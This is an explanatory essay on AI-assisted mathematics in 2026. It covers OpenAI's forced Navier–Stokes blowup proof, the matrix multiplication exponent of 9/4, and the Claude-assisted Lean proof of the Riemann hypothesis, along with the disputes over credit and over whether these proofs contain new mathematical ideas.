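The proof does not show whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it. Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that this is the better-known question.

### A vortex and its pulses

Allowing a force f makes the problem easy in one respect, because any flow satisfies the equation if f is defined as whatever the left side gives. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the flow goes to infinity.

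Two simpler equations show the difficulty. The function y = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. It solves y′ = y² + f with no force (f = 0), because y′ and y² both equal 1/(1 − t)². To solve y′ = −y + f, it would need a force that also becomes infinite. OpenAI's flow has to resemble the first case, with huge terms that cancel almost perfectly.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and shoots out along its axis in both directions, becoming thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius shrinks like √τ and the speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ. With a millionth of a time unit left, the core is about a thousand times narrower than at the start, and its fluid moves about a thousand times faster. The core's volume has fallen by a factor of about a billion. Because energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, its energy has fallen by a factor of about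 a thousand. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

The largest terms balance inside the core, but not in the ring around it, where the vortex joins calmer fluid. An outside force that made up the difference there would become infinite. The proof instead adds small rippling pulses to the ring. Their average velocity around the ring is zero, but they still carry momentum. Fluid that moves outwards while spinning faster than average carries angular momentum outwards, and so does fluid that moves inwards while spinning slower than average, because the two negatives multiply to a positive. Two families of pulses together make up the difference. An exponentially small force starts each pulse, and the vortex makes it grow.

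The paper cites precedents for many of these parts. Alexander Lifschitz, Eliezer Hameiri, Susan Friedlander and Misha Vishik had described how ripples develop on a moving fluid. Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi had used oscillations to supply a required stress in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

### What people decided during the 88-hour run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people directed the work. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model for four days and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. Some groups of agents got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

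Staff also set easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved the version with no outside force in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents off the other prize problems and gave them the Euler proof to start from. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to later prompts. The successful group of about 10,000 agents had received such guidance. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

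The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", compared with roughly $200 for each of the ten proofs announced in August. A search this large fits Gowers's account of models that succeed by persisting through many failures. OpenAI says that people chose the problem and decided which directions the agents should pursue, but that the mathematical ideas in the later prompts came from the agents' own earlier work.

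### Where the strategy came from

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid says that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates the change to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a blowup of the Euler equations in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Most specialists then followed their lead, looking for a blowup by computer and trying to prove that the numerical errors didn't matter.

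Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The pair start with a smooth flow and the force that drives it, then add a much finer ripple, chosen so that the force hardly has to change. The large flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and the result becomes the starting flow for a still finer ripple. Repeating this infinitely many times produces a singularity. The force is the sum of all the small changes, and in the pair's results for the Euler equations it was too rough for the Clay problem.

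As late as June, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that new results cast doubt on AI's promise in this area and pointed to a more human approach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already trying to extend that approach with LLMs. By 22 August they had a Lean proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. In their paper on a related equation, which describes fluid in porous rock, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu say they adapted the Madrid pair's techniques. Tao thought their variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

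It is harder to say how much OpenAI's proof owes to the same source. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the Madrid pair, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Scientific American also credits the pair with the approach the AI used, but neither name appears in the 16 references in OpenAI's paper. According to the published descriptions, both constructions use a large flow to amplify fine ripples, and both allow a smooth force. However, the ripples in the Madrid strategy have barely any effect on the larger flow, as Tao (2026) put it on Mastodon, while the pulses in OpenAI's proof are meant to act back on it.

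The answer was new, and the vortex with its pulses seems to combine known techniques in a new way. No specialist quoted in these reports calls it a new concept. Tao sees solving such problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding them, and he thought the main value of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work was in its ideas.

### The dispute over credit

Alpöge works at Anthropic, but he and Buckmaster were collaborating privately. They used Claude and Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put drafts into Codex. After word of their progress reached OpenAI, they felt they had to publish early, and did so just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later.

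Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their sessions, but said he did not know and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. However, it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Awan reports that OpenAI later went further and said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include August, when the pair completed their Euler proof.

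The rumour may have helped even if no mathematics leaked, because learning that a problem can be solved is one of the most useful hints an expert can get. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved a Millennium problem, but the false rumour that they had prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on one. The company says its agents' success with the Euler equations then led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

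### A blowup without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, losing their smoothness, with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this proof stronger than OpenAI's result. It settles the better-known unforced case, which September's proof had left open.

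The new proof follows the mainstream approach, which Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the expected paths. A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations and is discretely self-similar, meaning that as it shrinks it returns to the same shape at regular steps, for example each time it has halved in size. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

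The same logic applies in a simpler case, the square root of 2. Since 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more than 2, an exact root must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody has written out all its digits. For a fluid, the program uses interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits for every number it calculates. Buckmaster had lectured on this approach in July, according to an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon.

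Experts therefore had the plan but had not managed to carry it out, and the AI helped do that. The result is a new answer by a known method. The most important later result on the same equations took a different route, which suggests that OpenAI's construction has not yet become a tool for others. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also published a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force, the case that OpenAI's agents had settled in September. All of these results have Lean proofs, though Tao says the writing in the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work.

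### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega), describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. If multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations, doubling n multiplies the work by about 2^ω. Strictly, ω is the smallest exponent that algorithms can approach, not the exponent of any particular algorithm.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Work when n doubles |
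|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | × 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | × 7 |
| Best known by 2024 | 2.371 | × 5.17 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | × 4.76 |
| Long-expected answer | 2 | × 4 |

The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and a program has to produce them all. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October OpenAI published a proof that it is at most 9/4, and on 24 November a second proof that it is at least 9/4. Together the two proofs answer the question Strassen opened in 1969 by showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

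#### The faster algorithm

Strassen's rule for multiplying 2×2 matrices extends to large matrices because each entry can itself be a block, which the same rule then multiplies. Rules for larger starting matrices can save more. A rule that multiplied 16×16 matrices with 512 products would, if applied repeatedly, give an exponent of exactly 9/4, because 16^(9/4) is 512. For that size, the schoolbook method needs 4,096 products, four rounds of Strassen's rule need 2,401, and two rounds of the scheme that AlphaEvolve found need 2,304.

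OpenAI's proof showed that suitable methods exist without writing one down. It used polynomial multiplication, where similar savings are common. For example, multiplying a + bx by c + dx takes three products instead of the obvious four (ac, ad, bc and bd), because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) isolates and generalises one of OpenAI's constructions. A packing, in Pass's terminology, turns many polynomial multiplications into fewer, using only linear operations such as addition to prepare and recombine them. Packings can be combined to increase the saving, eventually producing explicit rules like Strassen's, with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4.

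Shpilka (2026) published another account of the result, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, on 27 October, three days before Pass's paper appeared. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists two further papers. In one, Houxi Lü extended the key step to more number systems. In the other, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the bound for all fields, the systems in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

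OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof counts as a new method by the test used for Ramanujan's series, because specialists learned a technique from it and reused it within a month. The proof works within an older theory that Strassen developed for comparing such problems. The result makes no practical difference to computing, because the matrices used there are far too small for the savings to matter.

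#### Why no algorithm can do better

A lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so finding a good example cannot prove one. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work is at least a constant times n², such as 2.5n², and a larger constant leaves the exponent at 2.

The new proof begins with an unrelated task called element distinctness, which is to decide whether all the words in a list are different. One way to do this is to sort the list and compare neighbours. The paper represents such tests as networks of small components, each connected to at most three bits, and proves a lower limit on the resources these networks need.

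Suppose an algorithm could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The proof uses it to compress the networks repeatedly until they are smaller than the minimum size. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

The number 9/4 comes from geometry. As Maier explains, the paper gives each tensor, or multi-dimensional table of numbers, a value that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, the three quantities form a triangle, and the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms. The proof also shows that, for every n, a circuit of arithmetic steps that multiplies two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For 16×16 matrices, that is 256.

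*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through two separate checkers. The proof does not rely on unproved results from OpenAI's other papers.

#### Did the lower bound need a new method?

Language models can almost certainly produce groundbreaking mathematics of the kind Ramanujan's infinite series represent, because an AI has proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is greater than 2, which none of the old methods could do. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was more shocked that an AI could prove such a bound than by its value. He had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He had doubted colleagues who were sure that ω was 2, but had no strong argument for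 a larger value.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had shown in the meantime that arguments like the one from October could never get below 9/4. This barrier applies only to that kind of argument, not to algorithms in general, so it did not provide the proof. It may have been a hint that a lower bound of 9/4 was worth trying to prove.

The "price" is among the best candidates so far for a new concept from a language model. It turns a question about algorithms into one about distances, and nobody had asked for it. But it has a close precedent in Strassen's theory, which also assigns numbers to tensors. Most of the paper's 111 pages go into making the compression work, so it will also take time to find out whether the price is useful apart from this proof.

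Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed an implication of the paper's bound on element distinctness that OpenAI had missed. The bound for a list of n items grows like n times a power of log n. If it also holds for Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that computers use, it is the first bound for a problem of this kind to grow faster than n. Go Check Yourself then wrote a Lean proof that translates such circuits into the paper's networks, so the bound applies to them too.

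On the way to a theorem about matrices, the model set an intermediate goal that was an important open problem in its own right. The result was well worth proving, but the model's paper apparently did not tell readers that it mattered, whereas a mathematician would have put it in the title. This makes it odd evidence about the model's judgement.

### Spanning trees, quantum proofs and class groups

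The late-November results came so fast that specialists had little time to judge them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson was still trying to take in that proof over dinner when the matrix multiplication result appeared.

On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, such as towns linked by cable. A method from the 1990s has an average running time proportional to the number of possible links, but it makes random choices. The new algorithm's running time is also proportional to the number of links, and it doesn't use randomness. The researchers credit the main ideas to an AI model.

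The case also shows how a new result can reveal something about an old algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. If a linear-time algorithm exists that works only by comparing costs, theirs has always run in linear time. The new ideas may still be more useful than the old algorithm, whose design does not explain why linear time is possible.

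Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE concerns how much a powerful but untrustworthy machine can prove to somebody with a quantum computer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers already knew that three messages between the two sides are enough for every such problem, and Liu's paper shows that two will do. It is too early to say whether the method is new as well as the result.

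Google DeepMind's result of 2 December had more human direction. It proves one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often different class groups occur. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. If √−5 is added to the integers, for example, 6 factors as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and the class group has two members. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed in the 1980s that a class group's frequency should be inversely proportional to its number of symmetries. There are two groups with nine members, one with 6 symmetries and the other with 48, so in the simplest setting the first should occur eight times as often.

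The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, so although the answer is new, it is closer to a collaboration than the matrix proof was. Cohen and Lenstra had supplied the statement decades earlier, including the idea of counting symmetries, which is the part of the work that most resembles a new concept.

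## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and whether it contains new mathematics

On 20 November 2026, the same day as his Navier–Stokes result with Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, so any new mathematics has to be in the proof. Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain all of it.

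### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which Riemann extended to complex values of s. Its zeros are the values of s where it equals 0, and the hypothesis is that all of them except −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part 1/2.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and the wave's height grows like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. Even one zero with a large real part would therefore make the primes much less regular. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate, called the logarithmic integral, is off by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees an error of at most about 1.1 million. OpenAI's October result, which allowed real parts up to 7/8, permits an error of very roughly x^(7/8). For a trillion that is 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes.

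Williams quotes a March 2026 interview in which Terence Tao gave one reason why mathematicians value the problem so highly. He was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. This was reasonable, since experts had been trying the existing tools for more than 160 years. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October, five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao still thought the problem was beyond AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

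### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

The proof that people checked is the code. Some reports say the proof is 250,000 pages long, but that figure refers to a prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude and decided not to publish.

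*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two of the files contain the whole claim. One defines the general statements, which extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves these statements and the Riemann hypothesis itself by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. Maier points out that the general statements do not cover the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include under the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

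Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis vetted by experts, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, including Breitner's, had accepted the proof from an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

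Michael Rubinstein ran further checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who also checked the code, put the chance of anything suspicious at "approximately zero".

The archive is long partly because Lean does not accept citations. A written proof can cite a theorem from a journal, but Alpöge's archive builds only on Mathlib, so it has to include a proof of every other theorem it uses. Even so, most of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. The readable edition has about 300,000, which is less than 2 per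 cent of the original. Rubinstein's team ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

### Why a ceiling is enough

The argument starts by measuring how evenly the primes are spread. Each power n of a prime p, up to a limit y, gets the weight log p × (y/n − 1), where log is the natural logarithm. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and their weights add up to 9.114. A smooth formula, y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.5772, predicts 9.092.

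The gap between the two numbers is the sum of the waves from the zeros, apart from a tiny correction. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the gap is at most about 0.046√y. For y = 10, that bound is 0.146 and the actual gap is 0.023.

To prove the hypothesis, it is enough to find an upper bound on how far the weights can rise above the prediction. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the wave from that zero would grow like y^0.6. Because a wave rises as often as it falls, this one would eventually exceed any bound that grows like y^0.55.

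The ceiling does not have to hold everywhere. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof establishes it in windows from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. For example, the window from 10,000 to a million is wide enough for the wave from the lowest zero to rise and fall about ten times.

Other waves might cancel the peaks of the one that breaks the rule, so the proof uses an integral called the Mellin transform to separate the contributions of the zeros. The ceiling applies to a combination of several prime sums rather than to the zeta function's sum alone, so the proof also shows that the wave from a bad zero would survive in the combination. This excludes zeros with real part above 1/2. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero ρ with another at 1 − ρ, so there are none with real part below 1/2 either.

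Number theorists understand this half of the proof well, and Lean has checked it separately, assuming the ceiling. The hard part is proving the ceiling, which Rubinstein calls the main inequality, or (M).

### Stepanov's method

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler setting, equations modulo a prime q. The equation y² = x³ − x, for example, has 7 solutions modulo 13, with x and y running from 0 to 12. An equation of this kind has about q solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number differs from q by at most 2√q. In the example, the difference is 6 and 2√13 is about 7.2. André Weil had proved the counterpart around 1940 with deep geometry, but Stepanov's proof was elementary.

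Stepanov constructs a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at every solution, meaning that the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero there. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there are at most d/m solutions.

Up to constant factors, Stepanov needs a degree of about mq + q + m². Dividing by m shows that there are at most about q + q/m + m solutions. For q near 10,000, the error q/m + m is about 10,000 if m is 1, 200 if m is 100, and 1,010 if m is 1,000. The error is smallest when m is √q, and it is then a multiple of √q, as the Riemann hypothesis requires.

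Ordinary primes are difficult because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and nobody knew a useful way to differentiate whole numbers. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which does not use multiplicity. Alpöge recognised it as a form of Stepanov's argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts his timeline of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which starts with the determinant from that proof on 6 October and ends on 16 November. An AI-written proof therefore helped inspire a much bigger one within six weeks.

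### The sign argument

Alpöge says he was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a toy setting. One appears to be Stepanov's. The other is new, and a simplified version works as follows.

Let M be a sum that ought to be small. Linking k copies of the sum in a chain leads to an equation

qN = M^k + R

where N is a weighted count of solutions and R is a remainder of known size. If qN and M^k have opposite signs, they cannot cancel, so neither can be larger than R. With R = −50, for example, M^k could be 30 and qN could be −20, but M^k could never be 500.

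Taking the k-th root gives a limit on M, and longer chains make it sharper. If R is at most 1000 × B^k, then M is at most 10B for k = 3, 1.26B for k = 30 and 1.02B for k = 300. Alpöge says this gives a very simple proof of the theorems of Weil and Pierre Deligne on equations modulo a prime. If other experts confirm that, the argument would be a notable new method by itself.

### A chain of theta lifts

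To get from the toy setting to the ordinary primes, Alpöge and Claude used automorphic forms, functions with a very large number of symmetries. Theta functions, which Ramanujan's mock theta functions imitate, are among the oldest examples. A theta lift uses a theta function in two sets of variables to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades. The new proof applies many of them in succession, and each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity in Stepanov's argument.

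Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this one line to astonish other mathematicians. The number is natural in hindsight, because √q is also the best multiplicity in Stepanov's method, and Alpöge himself asks what else it could have been.

Controlling such a long chain takes a lot of published theory, including Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of the solutions of equations, and results from Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number systems. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of recent work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of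 the Riemann hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### What nobody has explained yet

Rubinstein posted a first guide to the proof a day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality and two estimates that follow from known theorems, but it does not prove the main inequality. It breaks the inequality down into thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory and proves none of them outright, though it works out the simplest case in full.

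A much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), came out on 2 December. It simplifies the analytic half so that it needs the prime sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. It also combines the remaining arithmetic into a single estimate about the chain of theta lifts, but does not derive the decisive bound in that estimate.

People can therefore follow how the ceiling implies the hypothesis, and they have a rough idea of why a chain of theta lifts might produce a ceiling. They cannot yet follow the proof that it does, although Lean has checked every step.

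Many people want to close it. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge says that he set the direction. He had planned since he was a student to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He recognised Stepanov's method in OpenAI's proof and set out to combine it with the sign argument. He then looked for a situation involving ordinary primes that matched the toy setting, and guided Claude to it.

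From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The only suggestion he describes is the length of the chain, but he says there were tens of comparable moments. He admits that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups the chain passes through, and that for some steps he is paraphrasing Claude's summary of its own work. Claude therefore seems to have done most of the technical construction in the second half.

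Almost everything publicly known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. He says the cynical interpretation of the timing is false. Anyone can run the checks on the theorem without having to trust him, but there is no similar way to verify who had which idea.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that human guidance was decisive. An exceptional mathematician steered the work for months, and as far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. He adds that the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which people had spent years building and which has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the proof to Deep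 Blue's win over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

Some evidence supports his view. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt led to a smaller new result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week before. However, Claude's failure only shows what one version of the model could do before OpenAI's October proofs were available.

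Other writers put more weight on what Claude contributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move that no expert had expected from the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go. Claude's √X is a good candidate for such a move. Mowshowitz quotes a different argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Before November, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance.

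Yudkowsky answers doubts about selection, but not Marcus's claim about guidance. For this proof, Marcus seems to be right that Alpöge was essential. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the proof would be a collaboration, with less autonomy than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. This doesn't show that only a collaboration could have succeeded, especially as most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Having the model that found the proof try again with the October papers, but without Alpöge, would be a much better test than arguing over his note.

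### Is there new mathematics in the proof?

The answer is new, and mathematicians can use it immediately because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. It is less certain whether the method is new. Marcus wrote on 22 November that, so far as he had heard, nobody had found any new techniques or concepts in the proof. A day earlier, the Lean and Mathlib communities had written that they looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas".

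Zador sides with Marcus and compares the approach to a search through a vast tree of possible arguments. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five include the Riemann proof, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and when one step uses another, the two belong to different fields 29 per cent of the time. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs.

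These figures fit the idea that Claude's great advantage is knowing every field at once. But they are rough, because a program assigned the fields from the names of files and theorems, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician. They also don't show whether the proof is recombination, because a proof that combines known results from 12 fields and one that establishes a deep new link between them would both score highly.

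In March, Tao described two alternatives, a new type of mathematics or a new connection. The chain of theta lifts looks like a new connection. Stepanov's multiplicity and theta lifts are both old, but using one to imitate the other is apparently new, and it achieved what experts had failed to do for decades. If the main inequality still holds when translated into ordinary mathematics, number theorists will have a new technique, and the proof will pass the test for a new method. A sceptic could still call this recombination, though the same is true of Frey's link between Fermat's equation and a curve.

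There is less evidence for a new concept. Gangloff said in August that a new category of object, later justified by its consequences, would prove him wrong. The theta lift is an established operation, and chaining theta lifts is a new way to use it. The archive must contain many definitions that Mathlib lacks, but many of them presumably come from existing theory. So far no specialist seems to have identified one that others could use to restate their own problems. Sernau's shorter version should make this easier to check, since definitions that survived such drastic cuts are more likely to matter.

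The proof may also be relevant to Gowers's test of whether an idea surprises experts and looks natural afterwards. The √X suggestion partly meets both conditions, but nobody can tell whether the whole argument does until someone understands it.

### What a proof is for

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede asked what is left for mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. After November they went further, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is something people can share and understand, and that AI proofs such as this one have not met that standard.

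De Toffoli and Duede start from the special status of proof in mathematics. Scientists usually have to trust one another's measurements, but in principle a mathematician can work through a proof alone and see why the theorem is true. In the past, people also had to grasp the key ideas before they could prove anything, and those ideas then helped others to go further. Written proofs are full of small gaps and mistakes, and the usual defence is that somebody could fill in every step to produce a formal proof. Many people therefore treat the formal version as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

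Kevin Buzzard's comment on the Riemann proof supports their complaint about understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". But it is simpler to say that the theorem is proved and the explanation is missing than to deny that the result is a proof. Otherwise, if mathematicians came to understand Sernau's version next year, the same code would become a proof without having changed.

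Tao's distinction between proving a result and digesting it is more useful here. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing results. In the last stage of digestion, as McBurnett quotes him, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". On this view, the archive of 20 November is a very rough first proof.

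The October proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros has already been through part of this process, since mathematicians soon cut it to three pages. Alpöge expects short versions of the Riemann proof too, and says he may have made many poor choices in the original.

Tao also warned in September, before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. A famous open problem gives people a reason to develop new theory, and much of that reason disappears once they know the answer. This has not happened with the Riemann hypothesis so far. A working guide, a much shorter Lean proof and Holtz's paper all appeared within two weeks. But it is the most famous problem in mathematics, so this response is weak evidence that anyone will do the same for the less famous results in OpenAI's October release.

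### Masullo's manuscript

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft a year earlier than planned, a few hours after Alpöge's release. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Mowshowitz writes that, by Masullo's account, the manuscript is far from ready.

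Masullo's attempt is unfinished for now. If Masullo can repair it, mathematicians will have a proof that a person planned and wrote from beginning to end. They could then check whether it shares any ideas with Claude's proof, which would help show how much of Claude's approach people might have found themselves.

### The comparison with Ramanujan

Ramanujan's formulas were also known before anyone could explain them. Gosper used the 1103 series to compute digits of π before anyone had proved it, just as number theorists can now use the Riemann hypothesis without being able to follow the argument for it. In both cases, other people had to do much of the work to turn a correct result into mathematics they could build on.

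Ramanujan wrote down short statements that anyone could understand and test with a few minutes of arithmetic, but he left out the proofs, so Hardy had to judge for himself whether the strangest formulas were true. Nobody needs that kind of judgement to accept the Riemann hypothesis now, because Alpöge and Claude supplied a proof complete down to the last logical step. However, their proof is so long that hardly anyone can learn from it.

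Ramanujan's statements were also new, and nobody had been looking for them. Alpöge and Claude proved a statement that Riemann had written down and that mathematicians had wanted a proof of for generations. The chain of √X theta lifts is the part of the proof closest to one of Ramanujan's surprises, since nobody had been looking for it either. Mathematicians have had only two weeks to study the chain, whereas Zwegers explained what the mock theta functions were 82 years after Ramanujan introduced them.
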